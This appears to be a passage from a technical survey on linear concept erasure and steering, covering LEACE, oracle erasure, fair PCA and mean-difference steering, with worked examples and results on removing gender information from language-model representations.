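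In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao and colleagues took 15,000 word embeddings, half leaning male and half female, from which a linear classifier could predict gender perfectly. Removing one direction did not change the classifier's accuracy, while removing two reduced it to 50.2%. According to the theorem, removing one should have been enough. The discrepancy may be because the data were not centred. The matrix in the algorithm averages the products of representations and labels, which gives the cross-covariance only if the means are zero. With uncentred data and a separate 0/1 label entry for each class, the matrix's columns are multiples of the class means. These usually span two dimensions, and the first direction removed may be mostly the mean that the classes share.

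Varying $k$ is more useful with a richer label. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) replaces the class label with a numerical encoding of users' self-descriptions. In representations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the covariance with this encoding is spread over many directions and declines gradually across them, so a developer can control how much to erase by varying $k$. If $k$ is below the full rank, some covariance remains, and a linear predictor can use it.

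According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a few outliers can pull a class mean far from most of the class, so that a linear classifier still separates most points after the projection. LEACE has the same weakness because it equalises the same means. The earlier class with a few points at $-9$ is an example.

### Erasure with oracle labels

LEACE needs labels to compute the map but not to apply it, so it can edit inputs whose class nobody knows. If the true label of each input is available at the moment of editing, a smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a 2023 post from the research group behind much of the LEACE work, derives it by regressing the representation on the label, the reverse of the usual direction, and keeping the residual plus the overall mean. For two classes coded 0 and 1, the edited representation is

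$$x' = x - (z - p)\,\delta.$$

This subtracts from each point its class mean's offset from $\mu$, so the whole class moves rigidly until its mean is at $\mu$. In the example, class 1 moves one unit left and class 0 moves one unit right, so the mean squared displacement is 1.

No edit of any kind can equalise the means more cheaply. To close the gap between them, the average change in class 1 must differ from the average change in class 0 by $-\delta$, and any change with this property has a mean squared length of at least $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. In the example this minimum is 1. The three erasers differ in how much they alter beyond it:

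| Eraser | Edited $(x_1, x_2)$ | Cost of moving the means | Cost of variation lost within classes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels | $(x_1 - 1,\, x_2)$ in class 1, $(x_1 + 1,\, x_2)$ in class 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LEACE | $(0.5\,x_2,\, x_2)$ | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Orthogonal projection | $(0,\, x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Without the label, an affine map cannot separate the effect of class on $x_1$ from the variation within each class, so it has to remove both. Orthogonal projection discards all the within-class variation in $x_1$, which has variance 1. LEACE recovers the quarter of this variance that $x_2$ predicts.

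In the two-class formula, the expected square of $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$ is $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, so LEACE moves $x$ by a mean squared distance of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 / (\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta)$. This equals the mean squared distance for oracle erasure divided by $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that the best linear predictor explains. In the example, $R^2$ is $4/7$, which gives 1.75. The better a linear predictor can identify the class, the closer LEACE comes to matching oracle erasure without using the label. *LEACE* gives an example in which the second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives the label exactly, so $R^2$ is 1. The mean squared distance is then 1 for both LEACE and oracle erasure, and 2 for orthogonal projection.

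EleutherAI warns that oracle erasure can make a concept easier for nonlinear classifiers to recover, because the edit depends on the label. Suppose that a representation is a single whole number, that the two classes are equally common, and that the mean of class 1 is 0.4 higher than the mean of class 0. Oracle erasure lowers every member of class 1 by 0.2 and raises every member of class 0 by 0.2. The means are now equal, but the digits after the decimal point identify the class of every input. LEACE cannot add information in this way because its output depends only on $x$.

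In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on representations after oracle erasure often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original representations. EleutherAI therefore recommends oracle erasure mainly for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces it leaves.

### When the choice of eraser makes no difference

LEACE and full-rank SAL discard the same directions but project the data onto different subspaces. This difference does not matter for a linear model trained from scratch on the edited data. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* for any two projections with the same null space.

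Centre the data, so that the erasers are matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $A_1(A_1x - x) = 0$, and the change $A_1x - x$ lies in the null space. The other eraser has the same null space, so it sends this change to zero too:

$$A_2(A_1 x) = A_2 x.$$

Applying the second eraser to the first one's output thus gives the second one's output, and vice versa, so each output is an invertible linear function of the other. In the example, LEACE gives $(0.5\,x_2, x_2)$ and orthogonal projection gives $(0, x_2)$, and either output determines the other.

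A linear model with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ computes the score $(0.5\,v_1 + v_2)\,x_2$ from the LEACE output and $v_2\,x_2$ from the orthogonal projection. The model can produce any multiple of $x_2$ from either input, so training leads to the same best score if the loss has a unique minimum and does not penalise large weights.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, breaks the equivalence because the same score may need larger weights in one set of coordinates than in the other. As Holsteg and colleagues weakened the penalty, the differences between erasers on the biographies became indistinguishable from zero.

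The choice between orthogonal projection and LEACE matters more when nobody retrains the model that reads the edited representations, as is usual with large language models. Suppose a frozen layer computes its score from $x_1$ alone. After orthogonal projection the score is always zero, while after LEACE it is $0.5\,x_2$, the closest available substitute.

Holsteg and colleagues tested frozen Llama models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each occupation had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for how strongly its literal meaning does, as with "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the stereotype score at the last layer and measured how each score affected the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. Before erasure, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied these odds by 3.59 in Llama 2 7B. The factor fell to 0.80 after SAL and 0.85 after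 LEACE, where 1 means no effect. For the literal score, the factor fell from 15.71 to 5.90 with SAL but only to 12.14 with LEACE. LEACE therefore removed the stereotype about as well as SAL, with much less damage to information the model needs. The same paper introduces SPLICE, a projection that also preserves the covariance with a chosen task label exactly.

LEACE's tilted projection can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, it takes $(0, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers of some models grew until the computation failed, which never happened with SAL. They solved the problem by averaging the LEACE and SAL matrices. Any weighted average of the two still erases the concept, because both matrices send $\delta$ to zero.

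### The 2023 test on biographies

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a dataset of biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. They took one vector per biography from the last layer of BERT, without training BERT further, and erased gender from it. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. Iterative nullspace projection did not achieve this with a small edit. RLACE, an earlier method that searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close but took about a hundred times as long.

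Chance-level prediction of gender is what the theorem leads one to expect, so the effect on predicting occupations is more informative:

| | Accuracy at predicting occupation | TPR gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure, same occupation classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The paper's wording is ambiguous about how the classifier in the middle row was trained, but the contrast with refitting makes sense only if that classifier was trained on the original representations. With that classifier, the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its percentage of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

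Refitting recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The gap can widen again because linear guardedness and the TPR gap compare different groups. After erasure, any linear score for "nurse" has the same average over all women as over all men, but it may still differ between the women and the men who are nurses. The original classifier used the gender direction, and its fixed weights could not compensate when the edit removed it. A refitted classifier can compensate, and because its training rewards accuracy on data in which occupation and gender are associated, it may rely more on other features that help predict the occupation and also differ between men and women within it. Belrose and colleagues do not test this explanation.

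Since the choice between erasers with the same null space largely disappears on retraining, the gap of 0.158 probably says little about LEACE in particular. Holsteg and colleagues' results on all 28 occupations support this. They first trained BERT to predict occupations, then compared the erasers with and without retraining the last layer:

| | Accuracy, last layer unchanged | TPR gap, last layer unchanged | Accuracy, last layer retrained | TPR gap, last layer retrained |
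|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 0.142 | 81.6% | 0.142 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 0.133 | 81.5% | 0.129 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 0.121 | 81.6% | 0.131 |

With the last layer unchanged, SAL lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points and LEACE by about 0.2. After retraining, the two were statistically indistinguishable, even though this retraining included a penalty on large weights. A developer who intends to retrain the last layer could therefore use SAL, the simpler projection, with little loss. Even without retraining, LEACE reduced the TPR gap by only about 15%, compared with 58% in the 2023 test. The large improvement in 2023 may depend on using a BERT model that had not been trained on the task.

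## Fair PCA: reducing dimensions while keeping group means equal

LEACE keeps the number of coordinates in a representation the same. Analysts often want fewer, because compressed data are easier to plot, cluster or learn from. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to compress data, and fair PCA adds LEACE's condition that the class means be equal. In fair PCA papers, the classes are usually demographic groups.

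### Ordinary PCA and the fair version

PCA finds the $k$-dimensional subspace closest to a set of points with $d$ coordinates. Suppose the data have an overall mean of zero, and let the columns of a matrix $U$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A point $x$ gets the $k$ new coordinates $U^{\top}x$, and its nearest point in the subspace is $UU^{\top}x$. PCA chooses the $U$ that minimizes the mean squared distance between $x$ and $UU^{\top}x$. By Pythagoras' theorem, this also maximizes the variance kept. The best directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the $k$ largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

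PCA ignores group labels, so it tends to keep a direction that separates the groups if the data vary widely along that direction. In the two-dimensional example, the leading direction is about $(0.92, 0.38)$ and keeps 74% of the variance. The group means project to 0.92 and $-0.92$ on this direction, and if the groups follow normal distributions, a threshold at zero correctly identifies the group about 79% of the time.

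Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, start from a stronger goal, the best projection from which no function of any kind can recover the group. Such a projection may not exist. Suppose that every member of one group sits at the origin of a plane and the members of the other are spread evenly around a circle centred there. Any projection onto a line leaves the first group at zero and moves nearly all of the second away from it, so checking whether the value is zero reveals the group. Kleindessner and colleagues therefore weaken the goal in two ways. They consider only linear functions, and they require zero covariance with the label instead of independence:

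$$\max_{U}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^{\top}x \rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad U^{\top}U = I, \quad \operatorname{Cov}(U^{\top}x,\, z) = 0.$$

### The algorithm

For $n$ data points $x_i$ with labels $z_i$ of 0 or 1, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Subtract the average label $\bar z$ from every label.
2. Multiply the data by the centred labels and add up the results, $v = \sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\,x_i$.
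3. Find perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything perpendicular to $v$, and make them the columns of a matrix $R$. There are $d-1$ of them.
4. Run ordinary PCA on the data in these coordinates, $R^{\top}x$, and put its $k$ leading directions into a matrix $\Lambda$.
5. Return $U = R\Lambda$.

The vector $v$ is $n$ times the cross-covariance, so $v = np(1-p)\,\delta$. Every column of $U$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, so the two groups have the same mean after projection ($U^{\top}\mu_1 = U^{\top}\mu_0$).

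Centring the labels is enough for this, even if the data are uncentred. The centred labels sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every data point leaves $v$ unchanged. The algorithm therefore avoids the problem that uncentred data probably caused in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. The PCA step still needs centred data for its eigenvalues to be variances.

In the two-dimensional example, only the direction $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to $\delta$. Fair PCA therefore keeps $x_2$, which has a third of the total variance, compared with the 74% that ordinary PCA keeps. With more dimensions, the constraint often removes less variance. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, $k$ fair directions keep at least as much variance as ordinary PCA's components 2 to $k+1$. The constraint therefore reduces the variance kept by at most the difference between the largest eigenvalue and the $(k+1)$th.

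The running time is $O(nd^2 + d^3)$, the same as for ordinary PCA. The first term comes from computing the covariance matrix and the second from finding its eigenvectors.

For $m$ groups, the algorithm gives each group its own 0/1 label and requires the projected data to have zero covariance with every label. The centred labels sum to zero for every person, so they impose at most $m-1$ independent conditions. At least $d-m+1$ dimensions remain, so a solution exists for any $k$ up to that number. The same method handles several attributes at once. For example, gender with two groups and ethnicity with five would together remove at most five dimensions.

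Equal means for each attribute do not guarantee equal means for their combinations. In *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) warn that data can be fair by gender and by race while women of one racial group still face discrimination. One remedy is to treat each combination as its own group, which in this example makes ten groups and requires removing up to nine dimensions.

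### When equal means hide the group completely

Kleindessner and colleagues show that fair PCA makes the group means equal, but they do not prove what this implies for a classifier's loss. *LEACE* later proved that the output of fair PCA is linearly guarded. Further linear compression cannot undo this, because equal means stay equal under any linear map.

In one case, equal means achieve the original, stronger goal. If each group follows a normal distribution and both have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the projected groups follow

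$$\mathcal{N}(U^{\top}\mu_0,\; U^{\top}\Sigma U) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{N}(U^{\top}\mu_1,\; U^{\top}\Sigma U).$$

A normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so if two normal groups have the same covariance, making their means equal makes their distributions identical, and no classifier can tell the groups apart. This holds in the two-dimensional example if the groups are normal, since $x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. The argument also applies to LEACE and any other affine eraser.

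Real groups rarely have the same covariance matrix. Mean-matching fails in the circle example because one group has no variance and the other has a lot, even though their means are equal.

### Bringing the covariances closer

A stricter version of fair PCA also requires the groups to have equal covariances after the projection, $U^{\top}(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1)U = 0$. No projection satisfies this if one group varies more than the other in every direction, so Kleindessner and colleagues approximate it. Within the $d-1$ dimensions that equalise the means, they compute the eigenvectors of the difference between the group covariances. An eigenvalue near zero marks a direction in which the two groups have nearly the same variance. They keep the $l$ directions with eigenvalues closest to zero and run PCA within them.

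The parameter $l$ lies between $k$ and $d-1$. When $l = d-1$, the extra step has no effect. Smaller values bring the covariances closer together but leave fewer directions for PCA. On census data with 97 features, setting $l$ to about half of $d$ discards 48 of the 96 available directions before PCA begins.

This heuristic can discard more directions than necessary. Suppose group 0's variance is larger than the other group's by 1 along one eigenvector and smaller by 1 along another. The differences cancel along the diagonal between the two, so the groups have equal variance there, but the method may drop both eigenvectors because neither eigenvalue is near zero. Still, in a test on two ten-dimensional normal distributions with very different covariances, the variant with $l = 5$ completely mixed the groups in a two-dimensional plot, while plain fair PCA left them easy to tell apart.

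### The earlier approach by semidefinite programming

Olfat and Aswani had already constrained both means and covariances in 2018, starting from a different definition of fairness. They take a classifier that predicts the group and compare the share of each group that it assigns to group 1. Their measure $\Delta$ is the largest difference between these two shares at any threshold, so it is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the groups perfectly.

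For a linear score and normally distributed groups, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the group means of the score and $s_1$ and $s_0$ its variances. Olfat and Aswani derive the bound

$$\Delta \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{s_0}{s_1} + \frac{(m_1 - m_0)^2}{s_1} + \log\frac{s_1}{s_0} - 1\right)}.$$

It is zero exactly when the means and the variances both agree. They turn this into a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Here that matrix is $P$, which stands for the projection $UU^{\top}$. The programme caps $\delta^{\top}P\delta$, the squared distance between the projected means, and penalises the largest difference between the groups' variances in any direction. To keep the problem convex, it limits the sum of $P$'s eigenvalues instead of requiring $P$ to have rank $k$. The $k$ leading eigenvectors of the solution give the projection.

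If the cap on the means is zero and there is no covariance penalty, $P$ must send $\delta$ to zero, so the problem reduces to PCA among the directions perpendicular to $\delta$. The programme then has the same solution as fair PCA, apart from ties. With covariance constraints, replacing the rank requirement may matter. Kleindessner and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues' finding that the replacement could make the results substantially worse than necessary.

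Because of this equivalence, Olfat and Aswani's experiments also show what covariance matching adds to fair PCA. They reduced 15 datasets to five dimensions using PCA, the mean constraint alone with a cap of zero, and the mean and covariance constraints together. They then measured $\Delta$ on held-out data for linear support vector machines and for nonlinear ones with a Gaussian kernel. On a wine quality dataset, the linear $\Delta$ was 0.97 with PCA, 0.21 with equal means, and 0.06 with both constraints. The nonlinear $\Delta$ also fell, from 0.96 to 0.51 to 0.13, but so did the share of variance kept, from 50% to 37% to 10%.

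Adding the covariance constraints lowered the nonlinear $\Delta$ on 12 of the 15 datasets and raised it on the other three. It reduced the variance kept on all 15. The linear $\Delta$ never reached zero, even though the fitted means were equal. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee that the groups have equal shares above a threshold or rule out estimation error on held-out data.

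In another experiment, equalizing the means removed most of the age difference between clusters. Olfat and Aswani reduced a week of activity-tracker data from about 6,000 women to five dimensions and sorted the women into three clusters, as a health insurer might. After ordinary PCA, the share of women over 40 ranged from 9% to 43% across the clusters. With equal means it ranged from 33% to 39%, and with both constraints from 36% to 37%. An insurer that priced by cluster would have discriminated by age after ordinary PCA, but hardly at all after either constrained version.

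### Accuracy, fairness and running time

Kleindessner and colleagues compared their algorithms with Olfat and Aswani's programme, with two erasure methods and with a 2022 method by Lee and colleagues that tries to match the groups' whole distributions. They reduced synthetic data to five dimensions on a laptop:

| Method | Time with 100 input dimensions | Time with 800 input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
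| Olfat and Aswani | over 2,000 s | not reported |
| RLACE | about 20 s | about 260 s |
| Lee and colleagues | about 1.3 s | about 43 s |
| Iterative nullspace projection | about 0.8 s | about 1,270 s |
| Fair PCA, with or without the covariance step | under 0.5 s | under 0.5 s |

They also used 2,261 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the group label. The parity gap in the next table is the difference between the share of men and the share of women that the classifier predicts to be high earners. All rows use ten dimensions, and the row for Olfat and Aswani shows the stricter of two settings.

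| Method | Variance kept | Linear classifier: accuracy | Linear classifier: parity gap | Kernel classifier: accuracy | Kernel classifier: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21.8% | 82.7% | 0.18 | 93.6% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6% | 81.3% | 0.04 | 93.4% | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA with covariance step, $l = 82$ | 15.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 91.8% | 0.15 |
| Fair PCA with covariance step, $l = 48$ | 12.8% | 75.1% | 0.00 | 86.9% | 0.09 |
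| Olfat and Aswani | 15.5% | 77.7% | 0.03 | 91.7% | 0.13 |

Fair PCA removed most of the gap for the linear classifier and lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. It did not change the gap for the nonlinear kernel classifier. The covariance step reduced that gap, but only the stronger setting reduced it by much, and that setting lowered accuracy by almost seven points.

About 75.1% of the people earned less than $50,000, so a classifier with that accuracy and a gap of 0.00 probably gives everyone the same answer, which makes the gap less impressive. Kleindessner and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall and that their methods achieve similar results in far less time.

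To let users accept a larger gap in exchange for better accuracy, Kleindessner and colleagues multiply the ordinary PCA coordinates by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and append them to the fair ones. Any positive $\lambda$ brings back all the group information that PCA keeps, but a model with a penalty on large weights can make little use of it when $\lambda$ is small. With logistic regression, this produced trade-offs between accuracy and fairness similar to those of a leading method that changes how the classifier trains. Fair PCA took 0.04 seconds on average, including training, while the other method took 4.6 seconds.

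Fair PCA was also fast enough to process 202,599 celebrity photographs of 6,400 pixels each, while the competing methods were too slow. When Kleindessner and colleagues erased the label "glasses", every face came out with something like glasses on it, so a viewer could no longer tell who had worn them. Moustaches and beards gave similar results, but when they erased the label for hats, the edited faces they examined all visibly lacked one. They suspect that hats vary too much in appearance. A single mean difference can capture little of what hats look like, and equal means do not guarantee that a human viewer can't tell the groups apart.

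### How fair PCA differs from LEACE

Fair PCA reduces the number of dimensions with an orthogonal projection, while LEACE keeps the data in its original space and uses the projection that changes the data least.

For two groups and $k = d-1$, fair PCA is the same orthogonal projection as SAL and Mean Projection. It therefore usually changes the data more than LEACE does, but this doesn't affect a linear model retrained without a penalty on large weights. With a smaller $k$, fair PCA also discards directions with little variance, and these may matter for the task. It works well for data that will be used to train a new model, while LEACE is better suited to editing activations inside an existing network whose next layer takes all $d$ coordinates as input.

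Running LEACE first and PCA second erases the concept and reduces the data to $k$ dimensions with the smallest mean squared change, because every affine eraser must lose what LEACE removes, and PCA gives the best $k$-dimensional approximation of what is left. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) includes the reverse order among the methods it compares for hiding gender and ethnicity in face-recognition data. In that order, LEACE has to remove a direction from the $k$ that PCA kept, so at most $k-1$ remain.

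### A different goal with the same name

"Fair PCA" also refers to methods that try to represent all groups equally well. Samadi and colleagues introduced this goal in 2018, and Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, develop its statistical theory. Let $R_a(P)$ be the mean squared error when the projection $P$ reconstructs the data of group $a$, and let $R_a^{\star}$ be the lowest error that any projection to the same number of dimensions could achieve for that group alone. Xu and colleagues minimise

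$$R(P) + \lambda \max_a \big(R_a(P) - R_a^{\star}\big),$$

where $R(P)$ is the weighted average error over all groups. They show that, under certain conditions, a small $\lambda$ noticeably helps the worst-served group at almost no cost to the average.

Xu and colleagues assume that every group has mean zero, so this criterion does not account for differences between group means or equalise them. In the two-dimensional example, centring each group separately leaves two groups with the same covariance matrix. The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is then the best single direction for both, so neither group loses anything. On the original data, however, the group means are 1.41 apart along this direction.

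Both meanings are still in use. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (2026) searches unlabelled data for the groups that a shared projection would represent most unequally. *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (2025) extends the aim of hiding the group to canonical correlation analysis, which finds related directions in two datasets.

The difference matters when choosing a method, because both are called fair PCA. Kleindessner and colleagues tested both on the census data with a target of ten dimensions. The linear classifier's parity gap was 0.13 with Samadi and colleagues' algorithm, compared with 0.04 with Kleindessner and colleagues' version and 0.18 with ordinary PCA.

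## Steering by the mean difference: moving one class onto another

Fair PCA and LEACE apply the same map to every input, whereas steering edits only inputs from one class, the source, and leaves the target class unchanged. For example, the source might be toxic text and the target harmless text. Here class 1 is the source, class 0 is the target, and $p$ is the prevalence of the source.

### The smallest edit that moves one class

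Singh and colleagues define an affine steering function as

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} Ax + b & \text{if } z = 1, \\ x & \text{if } z = 0. \end{cases}$$

Among the functions of this form that make the class means equal, they look for the one with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s(x) - x\rVert^2$. Since the target class does not move, the source class must end up with the mean $\mu_0$. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the best way to achieve this is to add the difference between the two means to every source input:

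$$s(x) = x + \mu_0 - \mu_1 = x - \delta \qquad \text{if } z = 1.$$

Singh and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter proof. Let $\Delta(x) = s(x) - x$ be the change to a source input. The constraint fixes its average over the source class at $-\delta$, so $\Delta(x) = -\delta + r(x)$ for some remainder $r(x)$ with mean zero. The cross term in the squared length averages out, which leaves

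$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Delta(x)\rVert^2 \mid z = 1\big] = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert r(x)\rVert^2 \mid z = 1\big].$$

The first term is unavoidable. The second is zero only if every source input moves by exactly $-\delta$.

For an affine map, $r(x) = (A - I)(x - \mu_1)$. If the source class varies in every direction, $r(x)$ is zero throughout the class only when $A = I$, so the solution is unique. With fewer source examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance lacks full rank, so other matrices also reach the same minimum, but they all move the fitted source examples by the same vector.

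The proof does not require $s$ to be affine. By Jensen's inequality, the mean squared length of any change is at least the squared length of the mean change, which here is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Therefore, no nonlinear map can equalise the means with a smaller mean squared change. Singh and colleagues suggest nonlinear steering functions as future work, but these could help only if the goal were stricter than equal means.

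### Choosing where the classes meet

Erasure and steering become the same problem if the true label of each input is available. Pick a common destination $\nu$ for all the class means. The cheapest way to get class $j$ there is to translate it by $\nu - \mu_j$, so the mean squared change is

$$\sum_j P_j\,\lVert \nu - \mu_j\rVert^2 = \sum_j P_j\,\lVert \mu_j - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert \nu - \mu\rVert^2.$$

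Only the last term depends on $\nu$, and it is zero when $\nu$ is the overall mean $\mu$. This choice gives the oracle erasure that EleutherAI derived. For two classes, it moves activations by a mean squared distance of $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$.

Steering fixes $\nu$ at the target mean, which lies at a distance of $p\lVert\delta\rVert$ from the overall mean. This adds $p^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ to the cost and brings it to $p\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. In the two-dimensional example, where $\delta = (2, 0)$ and the classes are equally common, the possible destinations compare as follows:

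| Destination | Shift of class 1 | Shift of class 0 | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean, $(0, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| Mean of class 0, $(-1, 0)$ | $(-2, 0)$ | none | 2 |
| Mean of class 1, $(1, 0)$ | none | $(2, 0)$ | 2 |

The mean squared displacement under erasure is $1-p$ times that under steering, where $p$ is the fraction of the data in the source class, so the two are nearly equal when the source class is rare. If 5% of a dataset is toxic, erasure moves the toxic class 95% of the way to the non-toxic mean, and the non-toxic class moves the remaining 5%. Erasure also depends on the class balance of the fitting data, because that determines the overall mean. The steering vector depends only on the two class means, which is convenient when researchers balance their data artificially.

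The outputs of steering and oracle erasure differ by the same vector, $\mu_0 - \mu$, for every input. In the example, steering puts every point one unit to the left of where oracle erasure does. A linear model with a free constant term can absorb this shift, so it performs identically when retrained on either set of edited data. EleutherAI's warning that oracle erasure can leave nonlinear traces therefore applies to steering too.

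Conditional steering makes the class means equal, so it hides the label from linear classifiers as completely as erasure does. This also qualifies the argument that steering lets a model keep the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text. Steering and erasure differ in where they put the shared mean, which matters because the later layers of a frozen model still respond to position along $\delta$. After steering, a linear score in such a layer has the same average on toxic inputs as it had on non-toxic ones, whereas after erasure its average in both classes lies between the two original averages.

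### Variation within the source class

LEACE flattens the example's points onto a line and loses the variation in $x_1$ that $x_2$ cannot predict. Steering moves each source point to $(x_1 - 2, x_2)$ and preserves all the variation within the class. If both classes are normal, the shifted source class has the same distribution as the target class, because the two have the same covariance matrix.

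Steering moves every source input by the same amount, so extreme inputs stay extreme. A source point at $x_1 = 4$ moves to 2, still on the side where class 1 used to be, while a point at 0 moves to $-2$, beyond the target mean. If both classes are normally distributed, a frozen classifier that checks whether $x_1$ is positive still assigns 16% of steered source inputs to class 1, the same as the share of target inputs it misclassifies. If $x_1$ measured how toxic a sentence is, steering would leave the most toxic sentences more toxic than typical harmless text.

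Variation along $\delta$ within the toxic class is worth keeping if it reflects sentence length or subject matter, which later layers rely on, but not if it reflects severity, which a developer would be happy to remove.

### Adding the vector to every input

Like LEACE, most steering methods need no label for the input they edit. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes their common form, which adds the same vector to the representation at every position the model generates. Proposition 4.1 does not cover this case. If every input moves by $-\delta$, the class means become $\mu_1 - \delta$ and $\mu_0 - \delta$, and the difference between them is still $\delta$. Any linear classifier works as well as before once its constant term is adjusted, so the edit does not guard the concept against linear classifiers.

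The shift can still have a large effect on a frozen model. In the example, the classifier that checks whether $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive assigns 88% of class 1 and 12% of class 0 to class 1. Subtracting $(2, 0)$ from every input lowers these shares to 12% and about 0.03%. The classifier now assigns nearly everything to class 0, although a refitted one would again be 88% accurate. So a change in a model's output is not evidence that the classes have become harder to tell apart.

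Shifting every vector avoids the need for labels, but it also moves the target class's mean from $x_1 = -1$ to $x_1 = -3$, where there were few points before. Singh and colleagues found that shifting every vector in GPT-2 made its text less toxic than shifting only the source-class vectors, but also less fluent. Another way to avoid labels is to subtract from each input its own component along $\delta$ instead of a fixed vector, which Gaintseva and colleagues show is a special case of LEACE.

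### Steering with predicted labels

A developer who wants to move only the source class has to identify its inputs while the model is running. For the biographies, Singh and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender, with 96.8% accuracy on the development set, and steered the inputs it assigned to the source class. For text generation, they steered a representation if it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean, and found that this simpler rule worked better than a classifier.

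Suppose that a classifier flags a share $t$ of source inputs and, by mistake, a share $f$ of target inputs. If each flagged input moves by $-a\delta$, the source mean moves by $-at\,\delta$ and the target mean by $-af\,\delta$. The difference that remains is

$$\big[1 - a\,(t - f)\big]\,\delta.$$

With $a = 1$, perfect labels remove the whole mean difference, while flagging everything ($t = f = 1$) removes none of it. A classifier that is 96.8% accurate in each class has $t = 0.968$ and $f = 0.032$, so 6.4% of the mean difference remains, half from misses and half from false alarms.

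This figure doesn't depend on where in the space the errors occur, because every flagged input moves by the same vector. However, the location of the errors affects what a new classifier can recover. If the errors are independent of position and the classes are normally distributed, the best threshold along the line between the means is right only about 52% of the time on balanced data. Real errors concentrate near the boundary between the classes, so the 52% is only a guide.

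In the two-dimensional example, where the classes overlap more, steering the points closer to the source mean leaves 32% of the mean difference, and using the better classifier to choose the points leaves 25%. Overall accuracy can also be misleading if the source class is rare. If only 5% of inputs belong to it, a classifier could miss half of them and still be 96.8% accurate, but about 51% of the mean difference would remain.

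Lengthening the vector slightly corrects for the errors. With 96.8% accuracy in each class, a multiplier of $a = 1/0.936$, or about 1.07, makes the means exactly equal. In practice, researchers choose the multiplier by its effect on the output. Im and Li, for example, tried values from 0.5 to 3 on a validation set. With perfect labels, a multiplier of 3 would move the source mean past the target mean by twice the original distance between them.

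### A worst-case argument for the mean difference

Proposition 4.1 assumes that only one class moves, so it cannot explain why adding the mean difference to every input often works. EleutherAI offered an argument for that case in a post published shortly before *Oracle LEACE*. The argument starts from the problem that we don't know the model's own version of a concept. For example, labels for truth may contain human misconceptions, or the model may rely on a concept that only correlates with truth.

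Suppose the model's version of the concept is a linear score, $\eta(x) = \beta^{\top}x + \alpha$. EleutherAI assumes only that this score predicts the available labels with a lower expected loss than the best constant. The loss must be convex, and it must be monotonic, meaning that a higher score never increases the loss on class 1 or reduces it on class 0. Under these assumptions, $\beta^{\top}\delta > 0$, where $\delta$ is the mean of class 1 minus the mean of class 0.

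To see why, suppose that $\beta^{\top}\delta \leq 0$, so that the average score in class 1 is no higher than in class 0. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each score with its class average does not raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average does not lower the score in class 1 or raise it in class 0, so this does not raise the loss either. The result is a constant prediction, so the original score cannot have a lower expected loss than the best constant.

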